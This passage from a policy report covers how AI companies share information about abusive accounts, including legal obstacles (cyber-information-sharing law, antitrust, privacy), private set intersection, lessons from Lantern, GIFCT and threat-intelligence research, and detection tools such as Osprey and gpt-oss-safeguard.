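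Its protections depend on the definition of a cyber threat indicator, which Congress wrote for computer security. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the commands an attacker sends to infected computers. The underlying threat must be an unauthorised effort to harm an information system or the information on it. The definition excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, and anything the First Amendment protects.

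Much of what AI providers call abuse therefore fits badly. The ratings below are readings of the Act's wording, not court rulings.

| Conduct | Fit with the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model to write malware and break into networks | Good | The code and addresses describe an attack on computers |
| Using a stolen API key | Good | The thief has no authority to use the account |
| Jailbreaking a model | Arguable | A safety classifier may not be a "security control", because it mainly protects people rather than the computer |
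| Distillation through fraudulent accounts | Arguable | The service gives the answers it was built to give, but the customer lies about its identity and may pay with stolen cards |
| Romance scams and fake dating profiles | Poor | The deception harms people without attacking a computer |
| Covert propaganda | Poor | It attacks no computer, and some of it may be protected speech |
| Dangerous biology | Poor | The possible harm has nothing to do with an information system |

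The Act's protection may cover only some of the information a provider has about an operation. If a scammer also sends victims malware, the Act would protect the provider when it shares the malware's address, but might not when it shares the scammer's flirtatious messages.

FDD wants Congress to amend the Act so that it explicitly covers AI companies that cooperate with one another. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. According to MeriTalk, it would also update the government's sharing procedures and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. The bill's changes mainly concern attacks on computers and the use of AI to defend against them, so the status of chatbot misuse under the Act may remain unclear.

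The more immediate problem is that the Act expires on December 11, 2026. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. According to Federal News Network, it lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026. Congress has kept it going with short extensions. In November, 35 business groups asked for the ten-year extension (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Senate's version of the defence bill does not contain it. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long extension only if it comes with new limits on the cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech.

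On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a vote on a bill to keep the government funded. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the bill might also include the defence bill, and that Thune hoped to release the text over the following weekend. Negotiators were discussing funding that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. Congress extended the Act through a funding bill in September and could do so again, but the outcome was still open on December 4.

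If the Act lapses, companies can still share information, but with more legal risk. Information they shared before the lapse stays protected. Industry groups have warned that Gold Eagle in particular depends on the Act. The Forum's agreement has its own legal arrangements and remained in place during the earlier lapses, so a short lapse would probably not end it. A small developer that relies directly on the Act has fewer alternatives.

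### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Warning a competitor about a scammer is very different from fixing prices, but to show that an account is suspicious, a provider may have to reveal who the customer is, how much it buys and what it uses the model for. The 2015 Act does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or price information, even for security purposes.

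If OpenAI sends Anthropic a warning with the evidence and Anthropic makes its own decision, each company is still acting independently. But if all six Forum members agreed to refuse the same customer, the customer might call it a boycott. A shared blacklist that every member enforces automatically would be closer to such an agreement.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information for cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law. According to FDD, they made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices, and this has made AI companies cautious. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, according to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026). In February 2026 they asked for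 comments on a replacement, which would cover when rivals can share data, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026).

A group of state attorneys general also wants clearer guidance, but opposes fixed "safe harbours" that would make certain kinds of sharing automatically lawful. According to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, they prefer to judge each arrangement as a whole. This would make it harder for companies to disguise collusion as safety work, but also harder to predict whether an arrangement is lawful. That uncertainty is a particular problem for small developers that cannot afford much legal advice.

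AI companies disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary. They were discussing broader cooperation, which might include slowing the development of powerful models. Lawyers had warned that slowing development could amount to restricting output. That objection hardly applies to telling another company about a stolen API key, because doing so restricts nobody's output.

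Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on antitrust and export-control law, especially on distillation. Export controls can apply when an American company gives sensitive technical information to a foreign one. They may make it harder to admit a developer such as France's Mistral AI, even if everyone agrees that it would use the information well. Meserole also wanted companies to know when the public could obtain material they voluntarily give to a government agency.

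### Privacy law

Where the 2015 Act does not apply, a company can share only what ordinary privacy law allows. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts certain companies from disclosing the contents of messages they carry or store for the public. Its exceptions include disclosures made with the user's consent and those needed to protect the company's own rights or property. But such companies can generally give account records to another private company. How far this law covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

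If it does cover them, an American provider could more safely share a suspect's email address than the suspect's prompts, even though the prompts usually contain the evidence. The police user's requests, for example, were far more informative than the user's sign-up details could have been. A provider can partly avoid this problem by describing the conduct in its own words. It must also keep the promises in its privacy policy, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers.

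European law is broader because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which can include a network address or a card number. A company needs a legal basis for sharing such data, most likely "legitimate interests", which the GDPR connects with preventing fraud and protecting networks. The company must then show that the sharing is necessary and that the suspect's interests do not outweigh its own. Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences, which could include a shared list of suspected fraudsters.

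Developers that receive shared intelligence also have legal duties. A small European developer that checks its customers against an American company's list is processing personal data, even if it finds no match, so it needs its own legal basis. It may have to tell people where it got information about them, and the American company may have to meet extra conditions if the developer sends data back to the United States.

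These rules protect people who have done nothing wrong. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, told the Federal Trade Commission that privacy risks increase when businesses combine and match their data, and recommended collecting and using as little data as possible. If providers copied each other's bans without checking them, a false match on one service could shut a customer out of every major model instead of just one account.

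### Why plain hashes are not enough

Providers can reduce the harm to privacy by comparing lists without revealing them. The simplest way is to hash every item, as apps do to create OpenAI's safety identifiers. Two companies agree on a format, such as lower-case email addresses, then exchange the hashes and look for matches.

As with those identifiers, the receiver can hash its own guesses and compare the results with the shared hashes, which is very quick for some data. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and one powerful gaming graphics card can compute about 20 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a common hash function. The receiver could hash every possible phone number in half a second and look up the whole list. Hashing every network address of the older type would take even less time, because there are only about 4.3 billion.

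Payment card numbers are not much harder to list exhaustively. A card number typically has 16 digits, but the first eight identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. The remaining seven digits allow ten million possibilities for each issuer code. Email addresses are harder to list exhaustively, but criminals and researchers have billions of real ones from past data breaches.

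The companies could mix a secret key into each hash. Outsiders who stole the list could not then test their guesses, but every company that held the key still could. The companies could also give the key to a third party that does the matching for them, but they would have to trust it with the key and the hashes.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that their lists share while revealing almost nothing about the rest. One common version uses two secret numbers that neither party discloses. Suppose a small developer wants to know which of its payment cards are on a large provider's list of banned cards:

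1. Both companies use the same function to turn each card into a number, h.
2. The small developer chooses a secret number, a. It raises each of its card numbers to the power a and sends the results to the large provider.
3. The large provider chooses its own secret, b. It raises everything it has received to the power b and returns the results in the same order.
4. The large provider also raises the numbers for its own banned cards to the power b and sends those.
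5. The small developer raises the banned list to the power a. Both lists now carry both secrets, so it can compare them.

The comparison works because the order of the two steps makes no difference:

(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

The companies do this arithmetic modulo a large prime number, meaning they keep only the remainder after dividing by it. This makes it impractical to work out the secret power from a result.

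For example, suppose the prime is 23, the small developer's secret is 3, the large provider's secret is 5, and both companies have a card that becomes the number 2. The small developer sends 2³, which is 8. The large provider raises 8 to the power 5 and gets 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. For the same card on its own list, the large provider sends 2⁵, or 32, which leaves 9. The small developer then calculates 9³, or 729, which also leaves 16, so it has found a match. If the large provider's card had become 3 instead, the final result would have been 12. Real systems using this method need primes hundreds of digits long, because anyone could find the secrets in this example by trying them all.

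With plain hashes, the small developer could list every possible card number and compare its guesses with the banned list. Now it can't do this alone because it doesn't know b, so it would have to submit its guesses to the large provider as if they were its own customers' cards. The large provider can see how many items it receives, and would have reason to object if a company with 10,000 customers submitted a billion. The companies therefore need to agree on a maximum list size, and perhaps on an audit.

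The method is practical. In 2019 Google launched Password Checkup, which used a closely related technique to tell people whether their login details had appeared in a data breach, without Google learning those details. The Forum says its technical systems support confidential exchange, but it doesn't mention private matching in its published accounts.

In a variant, the large provider shuffles the small developer's items before returning them, so the small developer learns how many cards match but not which ones. This count couldn't be used to ban anyone, but investigators could use it to measure how much two lists of suspects overlap. That could help estimate how much abuse is missing from both lists.

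### What a match proves

Private matching hides the lists but does not make the matches more reliable. It finds only exact copies, so it cannot recognise an operator who uses a new virtual card on every service. It also cannot match two prompts that differ by one word, unless both companies first reduce them to the same template. The legal questions remain too, because the small developer still learns that a particular customer is on another company's list, which is personal information however it was calculated.

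False matches can also outnumber real ones. Suppose the large provider lists 1,000 banned cards and the small developer has 100,000 accounts, which makes 100 million comparisons. At the invented rate used earlier, one unrelated pair in a million shares a card, so the small developer should expect about 100 innocent matches but only one of the operator's 1,000 accounts.

The small developer should therefore review the matches, which would take one person about a week, rather than ban everyone on the list. If the large provider also shared the operation's prompt template, and the small developer investigated only the accounts that also matched it, the expected number of innocent matches would fall from 100 to about 0.01.

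## What sharing has achieved in other industries

AI developers have published almost no figures on how many abusers they catch using information from one another. Security companies, social networks and email providers have shared information about abuse for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. However, *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) noted that little research had quantified the benefits of sharing, although many people considered it important for fighting cybercrime.

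Sharing has worked best for things that stay the same, such as a propaganda video that people keep reposting, and for detailed tips about particular suspects. It has worked badly for network addresses, which abusers change constantly.

### What an indicator is worth to the receiver

A shared indicator leads to a catch only if the same actor uses the receiver's service, the indicator still fits that actor when it arrives, and the receiver can do something about it. The chance of a catch is therefore a product:

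chance of a catch = p × v × a

Here p is the chance that the actor is on the service, v is the chance that the indicator is still valid if so, and a is the chance that the receiver acts on a valid match.

In the earlier example, an operator spreads 1,000 accounts over many providers in proportion to their market share. Suppose two providers receive a network address and a prompt template from another company a month after the operator first used them. The values of p follow from the providers' market shares, but those of v and a are invented.

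| | Provider with 30% of the market | Provider with 0.1% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| p: the operator has an account there | Almost 100% | 63% |
| v: the address is still in use | 5% | 5% |
| v: the template is still in use | 60% | 60% |
| a: the provider acts on a valid match | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a catch from the address | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Chance of a catch from the template | 54% | 11% |

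The small provider gets little from the template mainly because it has nobody to follow up matches. If hiring a reviewer raised a to 90%, its chance of a catch would be 34%. If the template also arrived on the day the operator first used it, when v might be 95%, the chance would be 54%.

The large provider might have found the operation without help, since it holds about 300 of the accounts. If it had an 80% chance of finding it alone, the template would raise that chance by only 11 percentage points, about as much as it would for the small provider. But detecting the operation would remove about 300 accounts at the large provider, compared with probably one or two at the small one.

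### How often the same abuser appears elsewhere

*The Abuse Sharing Economy*, by Thomas, Amira and colleagues, pooled abuse reports from six Google services over two weeks in April 2015, covering 45 million network addresses. The reports concerned different problems, such as spam email, fake "likes" on YouTube and automated sign-ups. On average, 14% of each service's abuse came from addresses that another service had reported on the same day.

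Only 6% of the addresses attacked two or more services within a day, but they sent between 5% and 43% of the abuse that each service received. The 43% is the share of fake accounts that came from addresses that had also failed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Real people fail these puzzles too, and when the researchers counted only addresses that failed more than 90% of their attempts, the share fell to 10%.

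Six services at one company have little legal or commercial reason to withhold data from each other, so sharing between separate companies might work less well. But two chatbots probably have more abusers in common than Gmail and YouTube do. Thomas and colleagues argued that this kind of data could help new services with less mature detection, which is encouraging for small developers, but they did not test it on such a service.

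Companies and volunteers also publish or sell threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. For *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of network addresses and eight of malicious files over almost eight months from December 2017. They sorted the address feeds into six categories of threat, and in four of these, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed.

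To find out how much the feeds missed, the researchers used a large network telescope. In three months it recorded about 20.7 million addresses that were scanning the internet, often to look for weaknesses. The scanner feeds together listed 1.7% of them. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses, the feeds listed only about 10%.

Expensive feeds may have the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared data from two leading commercial vendors, in a part of the market where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, but on average only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type of indicator.

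Applying the earlier method for estimating undetected operations to this overlap gives a rough estimate of coverage. If the two lists were equally long and the vendors had compiled them independently, each would contain about 5% to 8% of everything there was to find. The true share could be higher, because vendors with different customers look in different places.

Four free lists contained almost 188,000 network addresses from one month, but no more than 13 of these were among the two vendors' indicators from the surrounding five months. A small developer that wanted good coverage would therefore need many sources and have to pay for at least some of them.

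### How long an indicator stays useful

Two-thirds of the abusive addresses in Google's data were active for only one day of the two weeks. Internet companies regularly reassign addresses, and a device that was online every day went through about 20 in that time. An old entry may therefore point to someone who has done nothing wrong.

Most of the scanner feeds that Li and colleagues studied typically listed an address one to three days after the telescope recorded it, and one took almost nine days. If abusers of AI services change addresses as quickly as Google's abusers did, most entries would be out of date by the time they were listed. The two commercial vendors were even slower. When both listed the same indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average, although Bouwman and colleagues found only 44 such cases.

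Some infrastructure lasts longer. In three feeds of servers connected with malware, more than 40% of the addresses had been in the same feed about two years earlier. Criminals may find these servers harder to move than ordinary infected computers. However, at least one of the feeds rarely removed entries, so the figure may partly reflect outdated entries.

Information about files stays useful longest because a copy of a file is the same wherever it turns up. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that technology companies set up in 2017, runs a database of hashes that members can use to recognise terrorist material. At the end of 2024, the database held about 2.3 million hashes, representing about 408,000 different images, videos and documents (GIFCT, 2025). A hash of an old propaganda video stays useful for as long as people repost the video.

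GIFCT's figures cover the database's contents, not how many matches members found with it. They are good evidence that rival companies can maintain a shared collection for years, but they don't measure how much terrorist material the collection has stopped.

### Who can act on what arrives

The closest precedent for sharing information about abusive AI accounts is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched in 2023. Its members exchange "signals" about child sexual exploitation, such as web links, file hashes and account details. Lantern had 31 member companies at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

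| Type of signal | Number shared in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web links | 574,702 |
| File hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 |
| Account information | 6,941 |

Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of these signals, not counting any action the company sharing the signal had already taken. The Tech Coalition calls this a minimum because reporting is voluntary and only 26 companies provided data. But nobody knows how many of these accounts the companies would soon have found on their own.

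The number of accounts that members acted against also fell. The total was about 133,000 for 2023 and 2024 combined, and the 2025 figure was less than half the yearly average for that period, even though companies shared many more signals in 2025. Changes in how companies count their results may explain part of the fall. The Tech Coalition also acknowledges a decline in signals containing account information, and it wants members to share more recent events because companies have often already dealt with older ones.

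Individual cases show more clearly what a good tip can do. Meta investigated a group that appeared to be arranging the sexual exploitation of children for money, and shared what it knew through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, then found 18 connected accounts and closed them. Without Meta's explanation, Block would have struggled to connect the payments to child abuse. The company that supplied suggested replies to the fraudulent dating apps faced a similar difficulty.

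Somebody at Block had to read that explanation and investigate. Lantern admits only companies with dedicated teams that can review signals and investigate by hand, so a small developer with no investigators can't join. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch, expected abusers to move to smaller platforms with weaker moderation. BSR thought shared signals could help those platforms decide what to examine first, but only if they had staff to do the work.

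Even companies with staff to review shared information can receive more than they can handle. An average-sized internet or hosting provider can easily receive thousands of abuse notices (Jhaveri et al., 2017, *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*). Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence. These customers worried more about wasting analysts' time than about missing threats, and many preferred a short, carefully chosen list to a long one. One team leader at a bank said that a threat intelligence team of six or seven people, with its tools, costs €1 million to €1.5 million a year.

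GIFCT's database requires less investigation, because a member can automatically compare an uploaded file with the hashes and then decide whether the file breaks its own rules. Twenty-four services, ranging from Facebook and YouTube to the text-sharing site JustPaste.it, were using the database or connecting to it by the end of 2024. GIFCT does not break down contributions or matches by size of member, so its figures don't show how much small companies contribute or benefit.

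Joining GIFCT also takes some work. A company must ban terrorist activity in its published rules, handle users' reports and appeals, regularly publish data on its enforcement and publicly commit to human rights. Four applicants published their first transparency reports in 2024 while trying to qualify. Seven companies, including Anthropic, joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

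### Why companies keep information to themselves

A company that shares a discovery does the work and mostly helps others, so it may prefer to receive information without giving any, which economists call free-riding. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled this for computer security in 2003. In their model, firms that share information can reach the same level of security for less money, but each firm has a reason to break an agreement to share.

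Suppose, with invented figures, that two firms would each spend $100,000 a year on detection if they worked alone. If a firm shares its findings, half of its spending also protects the other firm.

| Who shares | First firm spends | Second firm spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | $67,000 | $67,000 |
| Only the second | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Each firm gets the same protection for any of these amounts. If both share, each saves about $33,000, but the first firm can save another $17,000 by taking the second firm's findings and giving nothing back. The second firm can make the same calculation, so both may end up sharing nothing unless something rewards them for sharing.

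Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in 2005. In their model, customers buy more from firms they believe to be secure, and sharing security information can strengthen that belief. One firm's sharing then encourages its rival to share and to invest in security too. The benefits are larger in more competitive industries and for larger firms. A firm that shares still risks losing business if news of its security problems gets out.

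Neither model fits AI abuse very well, because the victim is often someone other than the provider or its customers. The people who talked to fake dating profiles were not Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic bore little of the cost of the fraud. Providers therefore have less reason to pay for detection or sharing than they have in the models. With distillation, the provider is the victim, which may be why the exchange that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly began in April 2026 covered distillation.

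Contributions to the older exchanges are uneven, as the theory of free-riding predicts. Fifteen of Lantern's 31 members shared signals in 2025, up from eight the year before. GIFCT's members can comment on whether they agree with one another's hashes, but only about 2% of the hashes had any comments at the end of 2024. The unevenness may also have innocent explanations, since some Lantern members had only recently joined and a company that finds little abuse has little to share.

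Some security vendors also hold information back. For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026), Galloway, Chang and colleagues submitted programs containing traceable network indicators and followed those indicators through the industry. When vendors passed the indicators on, someone almost always disrupted the threat. But some vendors shared only part of what they had extracted, which made the whole system less useful.

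Lantern's rules suggest how a small developer could contribute without discovering much abuse itself. A member can meet the programme's standard for engagement by regularly giving feedback on other companies' signals or reporting what it did with them, and 23 members met the standard in 2025. A small AI developer could likewise tell a large one that a prompt template had matched three abusers and 40 innocent customers, which the large developer could not learn from its own traffic.

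### Copied mistakes and leaks

Shared lists contain mistakes, some of them obvious. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox in lists of malicious addresses, and the Windows calculator in a list of malicious files. A company that blocked everything on such lists would stop its staff from using ordinary websites and software.

Blocking a correctly reported address can also hurt innocent people. In Google's data, 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic, often because many people shared one address. If Google had blocked sign-ups from every address that another of its services had reported, it could have turned away up to 16% of legitimate new users. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommended using addresses reported by other services as one input to a detector, not as a blocklist.

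Some entries in GIFCT's database depend on judgement. About three-quarters of its behavioural labels are for the glorification of terrorist acts. Companies may reasonably disagree about what counts as glorification, and a journalist may repost a labelled video to report on it.

Copying can make a mistake look like a well-supported finding. If one company lists an innocent customer and a second copies the entry, a third may believe that the first two reached the same conclusion independently. Copying is hard to detect from outside. In one feed of addresses used to guess passwords, 93% of the entries also appeared in a larger feed, and Li and colleagues could not rule out copying.

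BSR warned that if several companies acted on an unsubstantiated signal, a person could wrongly lose access to several services at once. Lantern therefore does not enforce anything automatically. It requires a manual check before a company shares a signal and a separate review by each company that receives it. Suppose ten companies receive a false accusation and each has a 90% chance of recognising it as false. On average, one would ban the user, whereas all ten would if enforcement were automatic. The reviews may not be fully independent, since every reviewer knows that another company considered the user suspicious.

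Appeals are an incomplete remedy. Lantern and GIFCT both expect members to consider them, but each appeal concerns one company's decision, and the user may not know that a shared entry led to it. Winning the appeal does not remove the entry, because only the company that uploaded a Lantern signal can delete it. Companies deleted 44,210 Lantern signals in 2025, partly because the programme limits how long they may keep data.

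Some GIFCT members remove a hash from the shared database once they have deleted the original video or image, because they can no longer check whether it belonged there. AI providers that delete conversations after 30 days would face this problem much sooner. They would have to keep some evidence for longer or withdraw indicators that might still be useful.

An exchange can also leak to the people it is meant to catch. Commercial vendors usually vet their customers so that attackers can't easily learn they have been detected. BSR noted that even openness about how Lantern works could help malicious actors manipulate it. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation, including Moonshot and Alibaba, are AI developers themselves, so they could apply to join an exchange that admitted every company that runs a model.

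### What carries over to AI accounts

The findings about network addresses probably apply even more strongly to AI accounts, because distillers such as Alibaba can cheaply replace their relays, email addresses and virtual cards. Banning anyone on that evidence alone would be unwise.

Prompt templates may last longer because changing them can mean redesigning the work. The prompt that connected Alibaba's accounts is one example. However, an operator who knew providers were sharing a template would have good reason to change it. Members of Lantern already share AI prompts, but Lantern's published results do not separate accounts found through prompts from those found in other ways.

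GIFCT's experience with files applies only partly to prompts. A reposted video is often identical or close to the original, but an operator can easily reword a prompt. Providers would therefore have to compare prompts by meaning, which would produce more false matches.

| What a company shares | How easily an operator can replace it | Likely value to a small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Often within a day | Low, except for searching old records |
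| Disposable email address or virtual card | With each new account | Low, unless the operator reuses it |
| Web domain | Fairly easily, but may lose its audience | Moderate, if the domain appears in prompts |
| Exact wording of a prompt | By rewording it | Low to moderate |
| Template compared by meaning | By redesigning the task | Fairly high, with a second sign of abuse |
| Description of the whole operation | By changing how the operation works | High, if someone can investigate |

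These ratings are judgements, because nobody has published measurements of how long each kind of indicator lasts on AI services. It is also unknown how often the same operators appear at several AI companies. The overlap could be higher than among Google's services, since the published cases include several operations that used more than one company's models.

The need for staff is the lesson from other industries that applies most directly to AI developers. A small developer would probably gain more from ten well-described cases a year than from a feed of a million addresses, but it would need someone to read the cases and check its accounts against them.

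## Shared tools and pooled detection services

A small developer that lacks traffic and staff can install free safety software or use a pooled detection service, run by a company that monitors many customers. The software saves a lot of engineering but comes with almost no evidence about abusers. A pooled service may have that evidence, but it usually needs to see some of the developer's traffic or customer records.

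### ROOST and Osprey

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that gives away safety software. Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google launched it in early 2025, and its partner companies provide money and engineers, according to Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*. Its main products are Osprey, which applies rules to events and helps staff investigate them, and Coop, a console for reviewing reported material.

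Osprey began as Discord's internal tool. It checks events, such as sign-ups, payments and messages, against rules. A rule might check whether an account's first post contains a link. The company using Osprey chooses which details to attach to each event. When an event matches a rule, Osprey can reject the event or label an account, an email address or anything else the company tracks. Later rules can check for that label, so Osprey can connect events that happen days apart on different accounts. Staff can also search past events, chart sudden increases and view the history of a single account or network address.

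Miller and Ayu report in *Osprey* that Discord was running about 400 million events a day through 2,288 rules in December 2025. Discord did not release its full set of rules or its counting service, which is closely tied to its own databases. Counting how many accounts share a card or a prompt is one of the most useful ways to find coordinated abuse, so a new user of Osprey may have to build a counting service.

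### What gpt-oss-safeguard adds

Most content classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, which a small developer rarely has. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, works from a written policy instead. The developer supplies the policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. The developer can change the rules by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model.

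OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with the tool OpenAI uses internally. A model succeeded only if it labeled a text correctly under all of several policies at once. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, the smaller version 43.6% and the internal tool 52.2%. Small developers can therefore get something fairly close to OpenAI's own tool for free. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and costly to run on all content.

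A developer that already pays for a strong general model might do better to use that than an open safety model. *SafePro* (2026), which tests AI agents on harmful professional tasks, compared ways of spotting unsafe instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model easily beat Qwen3Guard, another open safety model, but general models used as judges were much more accurate than either.

These tests measure judgements of individual texts. They do not show whether any of the models could recognise an operation spread over 30 accounts.

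### One rule at a ten-person company

Suppose a ten-person company sells a writing assistant built on OpenAI's API and has 10,000 accounts. A bank sends it a fake investment offer that one of the bank's customers received, and an engineer finds the text in one account's history. The fraudster has 12 other accounts there. The company could look for them like this:

1. An engineer connects the app to Osprey, so that every sign-up, payment and prompt becomes an event. ROOST's standard set-up also requires a message queue and two databases.
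2. The engineer writes code that strips names and numbers from each prompt and turns the rest into a fingerprint. Accounts that use the same template then share a value.
3. Someone labels the fraudster's template "investment scam" and writes a rule. If an account less than 30 days old sends a prompt with that template, Osprey labels the account "review". Because the first label is on the template, the rule covers every new account that uses it.
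4. Osprey flags accounts as they send new prompts. At the invented match rates used earlier for account linking, the company should find about ten of the other 12 accounts and, on average, no more than one innocent customer.
5. The company runs the flagged accounts' conversations through gpt-oss-safeguard with a short policy on investment fraud. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends sending ambiguous cases to manual review. The model can identify a high-pressure sales pitch but may not know whether the investment exists.
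6. A member of staff opens each account, compares cards, network addresses and hours of activity, and looks for an innocent explanation. At 20 minutes each, 11 accounts take just under four hours.
7. The reviewer labels the fraudster's accounts as a group, and code that the company has written closes them. Osprey displays the number of accounts about to receive the label, because one careless bulk action could ban many innocent people.

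The rule will keep flagging the fraudster's new accounts for as long as they use the old template. This is useful because OpenAI can block an individual user of an app but leaves it to the app's owner to stop that person from opening another account.

The software did not supply the first lead, which came from the bank, and a person still had to recognise the fraud and check the matches. If the bank had not written, the company would have had no template to label unless another provider had shared one. With only one confirmed operation, the company also has too few labelled cases to measure what share of scams the rule would catch.

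Child sexual abuse material is the main exception, because Coop can compare images with hashes of known material and send reports to NCMEC. In November 2026 OpenAI added a free classifier that approved organisations can use to detect previously unseen material, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST's descriptions of its tools don't mention a similar collection of scam templates or propaganda prompts.

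### Who uses the tools

In October 2026 ROOST listed three users of Osprey: Discord, the social network Bluesky and the messaging network Matrix. None of them is mainly an AI provider.

Bluesky has published the most detailed results. Osprey handles over 45 million events a day there and triggers more than 100,000 enforcement actions, according to Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*. Bluesky's staff now write 22 rules a month, up from 13 with their previous tools, partly because analysts no longer need an engineer to make each change. Chang gives no error rates, so the results show that Osprey is fast and convenient, but not whether it is accurate.

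Bluesky has a rule of about 20 lines that catches T-shirt spam. It labels an account as a spammer if the account is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a known spam domain. Bluesky could write this rule quickly because it had been dealing with the spammers for a long time and already knew their domains.

Bluesky, which had about 39 million users in September 2025, is not small. It expects to save about $70,000 a year on data storage, or roughly 70%, which implies that it will still spend about $30,000. A company with 10,000 accounts would need far less storage, but someone would have to maintain the system and learn its rule language. Shen acknowledges in *Osprey 1.1.0* that learning the language takes new teams some time.

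Kyodo, a messaging app with six reviewers, is closer in size to a small AI developer. It pays $260 a month to host Coop, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). That figure excludes the reviewers' time. The team handled about 5,600 cases in one week and sent 19 child-safety reports to NCMEC in under two weeks. If all six reviewers worked full time, they spent less than three minutes on each case on average. That may be enough to judge a reported message, but not to trace the operator of a dozen accounts.

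### How pooling restores volume

A company that uses shared software still sees only its own traffic. Payment-fraud detection shows what a company can gain from a service that combines many customers' traffic. At the fraud rate Stripe reports, a shop with 1,000 payments a month would expect one fraudulent payment a month, far too few to train a detector. Stripe sees the payments of all its customers, so it has far more examples and may have seen a card misused elsewhere before the card reaches the shop.

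Card payments also produce labelled fraud cases without much investigation, because people who notice a charge they didn't make can dispute it with their bank. AI providers have no equivalent, since someone who loses money to a romance scam may never learn which model wrote the messages.

Stripe sells the service, and its account of these benefits does not specify how much accuracy a small shop gains by joining. A good payment score also shows only that the payment looks genuine, so a scammer who pays for a chatbot with their own card could score very well.

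Pooling could help more directly if a service compared how the models themselves were used across providers. In the earlier example, an operator spread 1,000 accounts over many providers, and a provider with 0.1% of the market would have one of them on average. A service that monitored 50 such providers would see an average of 50 accounts.

A pooled service would also have many more innocent accounts. If each provider has 100,000 accounts, the service would have about 12.5 trillion pairs to compare. At the invented rates used earlier, 1,250 unrelated pairs would share both a payment card and a prompt template, compared with about 290 of the operator's pairs. If the service also required a shared VPN exit, about 12 unrelated pairs and 150 of the operator's pairs would remain. So a pooled service needs more evidence for each link than its customers would alone, but it is also more likely to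 have that evidence.

### Who pools what

| Service | What it could compare across customers | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Prompts, billing details and classifier results | The identities of an app's users |
| Model router | One user's requests to several companies' models | Requests sent directly to a model provider |
| Payment processor | Cards and disputed charges | Prompts |
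| Identity-verification firm | Documents, faces and phone numbers | What people do after they pass |
| Trust-and-safety contractor | Cases from all its clients | Permission to use one client's data for another |

Cloud platforms seem best placed to compare traffic across accounts, but it is unclear how much they do so. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks, with some exceptions, and that its staff may review what classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. This is a large change from June 2026, when AWS was still describing a fully automated system that stored no prompts or answers. The retained text stays with AWS, so it is up to AWS whether to search it for linked accounts.

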